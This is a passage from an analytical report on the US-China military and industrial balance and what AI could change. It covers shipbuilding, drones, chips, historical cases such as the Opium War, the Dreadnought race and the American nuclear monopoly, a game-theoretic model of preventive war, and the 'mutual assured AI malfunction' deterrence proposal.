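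The shipbuilding ratio comes from a slide that the US Office of Naval Intelligence prepared for a 2023 briefing. It compares, in gross tons, how much shipping the two countries' yards could build, most of it merchant ships. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, so it counts container ships heavily and barely reflects a submarine's weapons or sensors. One of the largest container ships is over 200,000 gross tons, more than twice the capacity the slide lists for the whole United States.

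The ratio is so high because the United States builds hardly any merchant ships. If American yards built one more large tanker a year, their capacity would double and the ratio would fall to 116 to 1, but the US Navy would be no stronger. The Pentagon counts more than 370 ships and submarines in China's navy. The US Navy has just under 300, but they are larger on average. China's merchant yards would still be an advantage in a long war, because they could use their docks, steel and welders to repair or build warships. American yards have been completing only about 1.2 attack submarines a year, short of the goal of two.

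China also dominates the production of small drones. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's consumer drones, and Chinese suppliers make many of the motors, batteries and magnets that drone makers in other countries use. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns of a similar dependence on Chinese circuit boards and says the United States may soon rely on China for older types of chips as well. Missiles and drones mostly use these older chips, so China's shortage of advanced chips does little to stop it from making weapons.

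### What the two armed forces have bought

The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied show what the PLA wants, but contract awards are better evidence of what it is paying for. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organisations won them, including universities and young private companies as well as state arms makers. This suggests that the PLA can draw on much of China's AI industry. The awards do not show whether the projects worked or whether units are using them, and the most sensitive contracts are presumably secret.

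Claims from Chinese developers need the same caution. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That comparison measures the system's speed, not the quality of its assessments. American lawmakers are also interested in links between AI companies and the PLA, and an annex to the House Committee on Homeland Security's November report covers Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

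The Pentagon publishes more about its military use of AI than China does. Its Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds, combines images and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on that contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion, and signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and vehicles in the 2026 financial year. These figures are contract limits and a budget request, so actual spending may be much lower.

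The Pentagon has had more trouble producing hardware in large numbers. It promised thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats by August 2025 under its Replicator programme, but had delivered only hundreds by then. Under a later programme, it planned to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 small drones by early 2028. Ukraine, with a far smaller economy, says it built more than two million in 2024.

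### AI and cheap drones in recent wars

In Ukraine, the most useful military AI has often been simple. Jamming can break the radio link between a small drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target, so some Ukrainian drones carry a cheap computer that locks on to the target and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures come from wartime experience, not controlled tests, and Russia keeps changing its jamming.

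The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 involved much larger AI systems. The US military reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that AI tools helped them sort through huge amounts of data in seconds and that people made the final decisions about what to strike. It is unclear how many of those targets they could have struck without AI, since the US military had planned for such a war for years.

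Iran responded with missiles and with attack drones that probably cost between $20,000 and $50,000 each. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as a $35,000 drone. The defenders also used cheaper methods, such as fighter aircraft and guns. American forces fired their own low-cost attack drone, LUCAS, which copies the Iranian design.

These wars point to an American advantage in experience and a Chinese advantage in production. American officers have used AI to plan a large air campaign, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Both wars used up weapons very quickly, and China could probably replace cheap ones faster than the United States. The war with Iran, like the Gulf War, is poor evidence about a disarming strike. Ukraine's small drones would be of little use early in a war over Taiwan, because most fly no more than about 20 kilometres and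 the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

### What would hold each state back

If AI could design a good new weapon in weeks, the United States could use its greater computing power to run many more AI engineers than China. But it would then have to find the factories, workers and parts to build what they designed, and China could build more weapons.

In a simple example, American AI designs a new drone in one month and Chinese AI takes three. American factories then make 1,000 a month and Chinese factories make 3,000. China catches up by the end of the fourth month, and after a year it has 27,000 drones to America's 11,000. A lead in design matters much more if each new weapon makes the previous one useless, as a better way of jamming might, because China could then have the larger stock and still lose. The lead also matters more for software, such as a cyberattack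 or better analysis of sonar recordings, because software hardly needs factories.

Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike requires building interceptors and satellites and then launching them. China would find it easier to build them, but the United States could launch them more easily because it is far ahead in rockets.

### Taiwan and the allies

America's lead in computing power depends on a few foreign suppliers. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race*. These include most of Nvidia's chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML makes the machines that print the chips. Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier, TSMC, now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but far fewer than in Taiwan.

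A war over Taiwan could stop most of this production. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the American lead would not disappear at once, but the United States could not add to it nearly as quickly as it does now. Huawei would lose much less, because American export controls have already forced it to rely mainly on Chinese factories.

The wider economic damage would probably be worse for China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, because so many of its factories put chips into other products. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of global output, in the first year. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes a RAND exercise in which American officials and companies found no good short-term response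 to the loss of Taiwan's chips.

Counting US allies makes the industrial comparison much more even. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition can match China's scale. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea together account for about 40% of the world's manufacturing, compared with somewhat under 30% for China. Allies make the most difference in shipbuilding. In 2023, China built about half of the world's merchant tonnage, South Korea over a quarter and Japan about 15%. China's advantage is 232 to 1 over the United States alone, but only about 1.2 to 1 over the United States, South Korea and Japan combined.

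The United States could not count on all of that shipbuilding capacity in a war. Japan and South Korea might stay out of the war, and their shipyards are within range of Chinese missiles. American law also bars the Navy from building its warships in foreign yards unless the president grants an exception.

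## What earlier shifts in military and industrial power show

China has the larger manufacturing industry and the United States has the better AI. Earlier large leads in industry or weapons provide some evidence of how long such leads last, how much they help the states that hold them, and how rivals react. The oldest cases provide the least evidence about deterrence, because before 1945 a state that was losing a war could not destroy its enemy's cities within hours.

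### Britain and Qing China

When Britain and China began fighting the First Opium War in 1839, China had a much larger economy. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about 33% of the world's output in 1820 and Britain about 5%. China also made more manufactured goods than Britain, mostly in homes and small workshops. Estimates by another economic historian, Paul Bairoch, show that this changed quickly.

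| Share of world manufacturing | 1830 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9.5% | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| China | 29.8% | 19.7% | 6.2% |

These numbers are reconstructed from sparse records, but China had about 15 times as many people as Britain in 1840, so its total output was almost certainly larger. Anyone who judged the balance of power by total output would have expected China to win.

Britain sent about 4,000 soldiers to fight the First Opium War in 1840 and had roughly 10,000 in China by 1842. The Qing army had around 800,000 on paper, but most of them guarded other parts of the empire, and many carried matchlocks, swords or bows. The East India Company's iron steamship *Nemesis* could travel up shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against the wind. In July 1842 British forces captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, which let them block grain shipments north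 to Beijing. The Qing government then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

The First Opium War is a better example than the Gulf War of a technological lead overcoming a rival's size. But Britain did not come close to controlling China. Its demands were limited, and to extend them it fought a second war, in which British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860. Britain also risked little more than its expedition, since no Qing weapon could reach London.

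The lead lasted for decades mainly because the Qing government was slow to adopt technology it could have bought. The scholar Wei Yuan urged China to copy Western ships and guns soon after the war, but officials did not build modern arsenals and shipyards on a large scale until the 1860s. This fits Ding's view that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. It is also a reason not to expect a lead to last that long today, when Chinese companies match American AI models within months.

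### HMS Dreadnought and the naval race with Germany

The Royal Navy completed the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. No other battleship could match it, including Britain's own. Britain had about 40 fairly recent battleships of the older kind and Germany had a little over 20, but Britain led by only one ship in the new kind.

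Admiral John Fisher pushed through the design of HMS Dreadnought over the objections of critics who said he was throwing away Britain's lead. He argued that American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships, so someone would have made the old fleet obsolete anyway. Britain could at least be first, and its shipyards could build faster than anyone else's.

Germany stopped to redesign its battleships and finished its first dreadnought in October 1909, almost three years after Britain. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which was too narrow for the new ships. That year the British government feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction, and ordered eight dreadnoughts at once. The German effort turned out to be much smaller than feared. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns) and Germany about 18, a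 ratio of about 1.6 to one, down from nearly two to one.

Britain stayed ahead at sea because of its shipyards and its budget, helped by Germany's decision to spend more on its army after 1912. The dreadnought won Britain no concessions, and talks on limiting the two fleets failed in 1912. Fisher also wanted to use the advantage while it lasted, and suggested to King Edward VII that the navy sink the German fleet in harbour without warning, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. By Fisher's account, the king told him he must be mad.

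A new way of building AI could have a similar effect if it made the leader's existing chips and data centres much less valuable. The country with the most computing power would lose the most. Whether it regained the lead would depend on how fast it could build the new kind of hardware, so factories might matter more after a breakthrough than before it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. This monopoly is the closest precedent for a decisive strategic advantage, yet the United States had surprisingly few bombs during those years.

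| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, NRDC count | Official total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

Two years after Hiroshima, the United States had at most a few dozen nuclear bombs, according to both official and outside figures. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). The government kept them secret until that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher numbers in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

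The United States would also have had trouble using its atomic bombs. According to the political scientist Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the air force had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry them between 1946 and mid-1948. All were based in New Mexico and lacked the range to reach Soviet targets from home. A crew of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the crews together could prepare two a day. At that rate, 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack. Bomber crews made 303 runs and typically missed by 10,100 feet (about three kilometres), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

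The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and in March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack. American planners thought the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some said two. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for as long as it took, and then mobilise an army to win Europe back. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry, but would probably not break the population's will and might strengthen it.

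The United States was about as slow to turn its nuclear lead into a usable force as Pimpale expects a leader in AI to be. At least 157 of its 170 bombs in 1949 were less than two years old, so for most of its nuclear monopoly it had a large scientific lead but a very small arsenal.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that this idea had support within the government. The official board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the country had to redefine aggression and that its armed forces should be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Harry Truman with those paragraphs marked for attention and did not try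 to discredit them.

Officials who publicly advocated preventive war fared worse. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's air power before it could attack was a form of defence. The head of the Air Force removed him after he recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had made a similar case in a speech that August, calling for a willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

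Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against taking the memoirs as a record of what officials thought in the late 1940s, because Truman described that period using ideas about deterrence that developed later.

In April 1950, U.S. officials completed *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper that considered war with the Soviet Union as one of four possible courses. They rejected war partly because they did not expect to win quickly. They thought atomic bombing would be a powerful blow but would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still occupy most of Eurasia. The paper also raised moral and political objections: a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, people in Western Europe would doubt that it was just, and the victor would struggle to create a tolerable international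 order.

The officials made one exception, which was that the United States should try to strike first if a Soviet attack was imminent. Strategists call this preemption, whereas preventive war is a response to a distant threat.

The military objection would carry less weight for a state whose AI could disarm its rival. The moral objection would remain, but nobody can tell from this case whether it alone would have been enough. The United States also had less to fear from waiting than the phrase "end of the monopoly" suggests. Its economy was almost three times the size of the Soviet one in 1949, and officials wrote that the non-communist world's potential was far superior. They expected to keep most of their other advantages after the monopoly ended.

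### What the monopoly achieved

The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. Stalin cut the city's road, rail and river links in June 1948 because the United States, Britain and France were creating a West German state, which he saw as a threat. But in Avey's account, the Soviet leaders tried to keep the risk of war low. They started with minor harassment to see how the Americans would respond. They did not prepare for a wider war, and they let food and coal reach West Berlin from the surrounding Soviet zone. They also did not disrupt the airlift, though they could have ruined it without firing on aircraft by jamming radars, and Soviet officers kept working with Western ones to manage the air routes. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of the West German state.

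Avey acknowledges little direct evidence that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons when they planned the blockade. But there is good evidence that they feared the weapons in general. Stalin told his scientists that Hiroshima had broken the balance, and he worried in 1950 that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. The one American attempt at a nuclear threat during the crisis was feeble. Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and the Soviet government probably knew it.

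The American nuclear monopoly achieved almost nothing in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops were already there, and communist parties took full control of one country after another, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Stalin gave way elsewhere. He accepted Truman's refusal of an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and dropped his demand for control of the Turkish Straits. But he also cared less about those places, so the bomb may have had little to do with his concessions.

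This record resembles Fearon's auction, which the stronger side does not always win. The Soviet Union could not yet destroy an American city, but it could overrun Western Europe, and that threat was large enough to limit what the Americans demanded. NSC-68, a 1950 National Security Council report, stated that the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

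The historian David Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concluded that the monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more cautious about using force but less willing to compromise, because they were afraid of looking weak. They deliberately took a hard line in public, and Stalin said that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. They also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international agency. One explanation, which Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, is that they saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A country that led in AI and offered to share control on its own terms could meet the same suspicion.

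### How the monopoly ended

The most important Soviet reaction to the American atomic bomb was a crash programme to build one, which Stalin ordered as soon as the war was over, despite the state of the economy. Spies inside the American project saved Soviet scientists a year or two, according to the historian William Burr (2009). American intelligence analysts, who did not know how much the spies had taken, estimated in 1948 and 1949 that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950.

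The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, a weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on paper filters. The detection network had raised 111 earlier alarms, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. More flights collected more dust, British aircraft found traces north of Scotland, and the US Navy found them in rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Chemists worked out from the debris that the bomb had used plutonium and had exploded in the last days of August.

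The Americans found out so fast partly by luck, since the network had begun routine operation only that spring. On 9 September, the director of the CIA told Truman about "abnormal" radioactivity over the North Pacific, in a report that Foreign Policy later published. On 20 September, CIA analysts who had little contact with the scientists still put out another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

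The United States kept its lead in usable nuclear weapons after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly in 1949. At the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs it could deliver, while the United States had 438 by the official count. Even so, Burr notes that the test helped persuade Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, so a small deterrent that barely worked was enough to make the Soviet Union bolder.

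### The United States and China's first bomb

Fifteen years later, China was about to get the bomb, and the United States, which had more than 15,000 warheads, considered stopping it by force. President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s, according to an adviser cited in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). The head of the American arms control agency recalled Kennedy thinking aloud about having an "anonymous airplane" destroy the Chinese facilities.

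Kennedy first sought Soviet help against China's nuclear program. He raised it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961 without success. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman tried again in Moscow, but Khrushchev would not admit to being worried. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes an idea for the two countries to arrange an "accidental" bombing, though no record shows that Harriman proposed it. American officials then planned air attacks without Soviet help and talked with Taiwan's government about a raid by its commandos.

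Robert Johnson, a State Department official, did much to undermine the case for an attack. In late 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia, and that attacking without Soviet support would do serious political damage. A State Department study from that October, included in a National Security Archive collection, described the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attacks on its own territory. By 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was also facing an election. He and his advisers decided that the United States could tolerate the threat of a nuclear China, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

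They made this decision with poor information. American analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium and were startled to find that it had used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plants they thought mattered most might have delayed China less than they expected. A government considering an attack on a rival's AI project would face a similar and probably worse problem, because it would have to know which data centres held the important work.

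The United States decided not to attack in the late 1940s and in 1964, but states do not always hold back. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries bombed had a nuclear weapon or an army that could overrun the attacker's allies.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

China had a few nuclear weapons by 1969, but the Soviet Union still threatened it. In March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) argues that Mao meant to deter Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression, and in the following months they offered talks while hinting that they might destroy China's nuclear facilities.

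China ignored the early hints but changed its mind after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. Chinese leaders seem to have reasoned that the Soviets would not have asked if their threats were empty. They agreed to negotiate a few weeks later. Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear coercion, but it was a small one. The talks produced no conclusive settlement for more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

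The Soviet threat also frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow probably wanted. They began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. In October they left Beijing, and on the 18th they put their nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so. If a state leading in AI tried to use its advantage to extract concessions, as Pimpale expects it would, it would need to frighten its rival enough to make it give way, but not so much that it prepared to launch nuclear weapons.

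Gerson also found that in 1969 China relied more on its huge army and the prospect of an endless war on its territory to deter an attack than on its new nuclear weapons. China now has several hundred warheads as well as a large army, so it is in a much stronger position than it was then, even against a rival with better technology.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was supposed to stop a large Soviet missile attack, partly with lasers and interceptors in space. The United States spent about $30 billion on it in ten years but never deployed such a defence. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that laser and particle-beam weapons would need at least another decade of research before anyone could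 tell whether they would work.

The programme is a useful test because the Soviet Union had to react before it knew whether the breakthrough was real. Some Soviet scientists argued early on that decoys and faster-burning missiles would defeat the system for much less than it would cost to build. The American government accepted the same standard. Paul Nitze, a presidential adviser who had led the writing of *NSC 68*, said in 1985 that the United States should deploy a defence only if adding to it cost less than adding missiles to beat it. This is the cost-exchange ratio in Pimpale's argument, and the defence did not meet this standard with the technology of the 1980s.

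Soviet fear of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence programme, still affected arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge cuts in their nuclear arsenals. The deal collapsed because Gorbachev wanted the programme confined to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Four months later Gorbachev dropped this demand as a condition for an agreement on shorter-range missiles, and the two countries signed a treaty banning them in December 1987.

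Some of Reagan's supporters credit his Strategic Defense Initiative with forcing Soviet concessions or exhausting the Soviet economy. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studied Soviet documents, found little support for this and thought the programme had mostly hindered disarmament. In either case, a technology that did not exist affected negotiations for several years. AI capabilities that do not yet exist could do the same, and cheaper interceptors might one day pass Nitze's test, which requires that adding defences cost less than adding the missiles to overcome them.

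### Counting power transitions and wars

Single cases can mislead, so some scholars have looked for patterns across many. The political scientist Graham Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017) covers 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Allison calls the danger the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens' growth.

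The count depends on which cases are included. Scholars are more likely to overlook rivalries that faded away than ones that led to great wars. If Allison missed another 16 peaceful transitions, the share ending in war would fall from 75% to 37.5%. Critics also object to some of the cases he included. Japan, for example, was never close to overtaking the United States before it attacked Pearl Harbor, and its leaders knew that.

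For nuclear powers, the dates of these transitions matter more than the total. Fourteen of the 16 came before 1945, and 12 of those ended in war. The two later ones, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990, did not. If each had carried the same 12-in-14 chance of war as the earlier ones, the chance that both would stay peaceful would have been about 2%, so the risk of war had probably fallen. But Germany has no nuclear weapons and its neighbours are its allies. That leaves only the Cold War as a transition between nuclear-armed rivals, and one case is too little evidence for a useful statistical estimate.

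Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars are usually started by dominant military powers, which do so when they expect a deep decline they cannot otherwise stop. In this theory, the danger is greatest when a state is still militarily superior but has fewer people, less industry or less territory than a rising rival. Copeland argues that German leaders chose war in 1914 because they expected Russia to become unbeatable within a few years.

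This theory predicts the restraint of the late 1940s surprisingly well, because the United States was losing its nuclear monopoly but not its economic superiority. It implies more danger if a state that is militarily strong today expects AI to make its rival permanently dominant. China would be in that position if it believed this about the United States, and so would the United States if its government thought Chinese industry would come out ahead in an industrial explosion.

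Copeland's cases also have problems. Historians still disagree about whether German leaders wanted a great war in 1914 or blundered into one, and leaders who want a war for other reasons can always claim that their country will be weaker if it waits. Many declining powers never attack. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 great-power declines since 1870 and found in 2011 that most of the states cut back their commitments instead. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it collapsed in 1991, but it did not start a war to save itself. Copeland includes Cold War crises, but none of them became a major war, so his evidence that decline causes such wars predates nuclear weapons.

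### How far AI resembles the bomb

Writers on AI compare it to nuclear weapons more readily than to steamships. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Many critics reject the comparison because the technologies are so different, but Hatz argues that it can still be useful, since we can also learn from a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study the history, but it does not justify using the history to predict how an AI lead would turn out, because the accuracy of such predictions depends on how similar the two technologies are.

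One large difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI is general-purpose. Every government understood what the atomic bomb was after Hiroshima. AI is more like steam power, which pumped out mines and spun cotton for more than 60 years before it drove the warship *Nemesis* up Chinese rivers. A Modern War Institute article predicts that people will recognise superintelligence gradually, perhaps some time after it arrives. The balance of power could therefore shift through many small improvements in sensors, factories and software rather than all at once.

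AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb or the battleship. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, and Germany needed almost three to match *Dreadnought*, while Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months. A stolen bomb design was of little use without uranium, reactors and years of construction, but anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind even a project as secret as Los Alamos, where American scientists built the first bomb. A long monopoly on AI is therefore unlikely unless progress becomes so fast that a seven-month lead is enough to secure one, or the follower runs short of chips.

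Measuring a rival's strength is also harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A Soviet spy could report how many bombs the United States had, and the number meant roughly the same thing to both governments. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that measures of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments might therefore each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win. Chips are easier to count than abilities, so some of the proposals Hatz reviews would control them much as governments control uranium and plutonium. But Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its low estimate, so chip counts are also very uncertain.

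Governments built and owned the first atomic bombs. President Truman kept them in civilian custody in peacetime, and few officials knew how many there were. Private companies build the best AI and sell access to it around the world, so the dreadnought race is a closer comparison. British shipyards built these battleships for foreign customers, including Brazil and the Ottoman Empire, and in August 1914 the British government seized two Ottoman ships just before delivery. A government could seize a data centre in the same way, but it could not take back a model once the developer had published its weights.

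The most important difference is that the weaker state would already have a nuclear arsenal to lose. In 1949 and 1964, the question was whether to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so a lead in AI would have to overcome an arsenal that the other state had spent decades learning to protect, and no state has ever taken away another's working nuclear deterrent by force.

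## Would a state that is falling behind attack first?

A government might attack while its nuclear weapons still work if it expects a rival's AI to make them useless. This would be a preventive war, like the one against the Soviet Union that American officials considered and rejected. A government worried about AI could instead try to sabotage a rival's AI projects without starting a full-scale war.

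### The commitment problem

Fearon, who argues that nuclear weapons will still protect the weaker state, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments fight at all. War is costly, so both sides would usually prefer some division of what they are disputing to fighting over it. One of Fearon's answers is that governments disagree about who would win and have reasons to bluff. Another is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is called the commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even when each government knows exactly what the other's strength and aims are.

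Suppose a declining state and a rising state both want a territory that is worth 1 to its owner in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later. A war settles who owns the territory for good, but the damage costs the declining state cA and the rising state cB in every period from then on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect

2(p1 − cA)

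If it keeps the peace, it can get at most

1 + p2 + cB

The 1 is the whole territory, which is the most the rising state can offer in the first period. In the second period it will give up no more than p2 + cB, because beyond that it would do better to fight. It can promise now to give up more later, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is stronger.

| Case | p1 | p2 | Cost to each side per period | Fighting now | Best possible peace |
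|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Large shift, nuclear retaliation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Small shift, cheap war | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Even match now, cheap war | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.25 |

The declining state gains by attacking only in the first case, even if the rising state offers it everything in the first period. With the same shift in power, war stops being worthwhile once it causes each side losses of more than about 0.13 per period. Nuclear retaliation could easily cause greater losses than that.

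AI could weaken this protection by changing the second period. If the rising state will later be able to disarm the declining state with almost no harm to itself, p2 and the rising state's later cost of war both fall to about zero. The best possible peace for the declining state in the nuclear case is then worth 1 instead of 1.6. Fighting is still worth only 0.8, so the declining state should wait. But if the rising state's dominance would last for ten periods instead of two, fighting is worth 4 and peace is still worth only 1, so the declining state does better by attacking.

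A government that expects permanent domination might therefore accept a war it would otherwise have avoided. But if the damage in each period is greater than p1, fighting is worse than getting nothing, however long the domination would last. Leaders would have to judge for themselves whether life under a dominant rival would be worse than a nuclear war, because the model cannot determine this.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

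*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes managing this danger through mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. Under MAIM, each state deters its rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that would achieve it.

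A worried state would begin with espionage, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a rival's training runs, and could eventually bomb its data centres. Each step is supposed to warn the rival that the next will be worse. Delaney lists further steps that a desperate government might consider, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country, but thinks the more violent steps are much less likely.

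Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy and states have strong reasons to attempt it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage is easy because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground, most AI companies have weak security, and only a few suppliers make the best chips. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down.

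The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which both sides could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. But under MAIM, states threaten to act before a rival's project succeeds, not to retaliate afterwards, so sabotage can work even if nobody finds out who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Delaney separates the claim that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. MAIM requires all three steps, so its overall probability is about 25%. If each estimate were ten percentage points lower, the result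 would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but MAIM can be less likely than not even if each of its steps is more likely than not.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

Satellites can show how many data centres a rival has, but not what runs inside them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a better algorithm may matter as much as more chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, so Chinese intelligence would have many places to watch. Chinese spies could also use what they learned to copy the work, and the United States could not easily tell whether they meant to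 monitor it or copy it.

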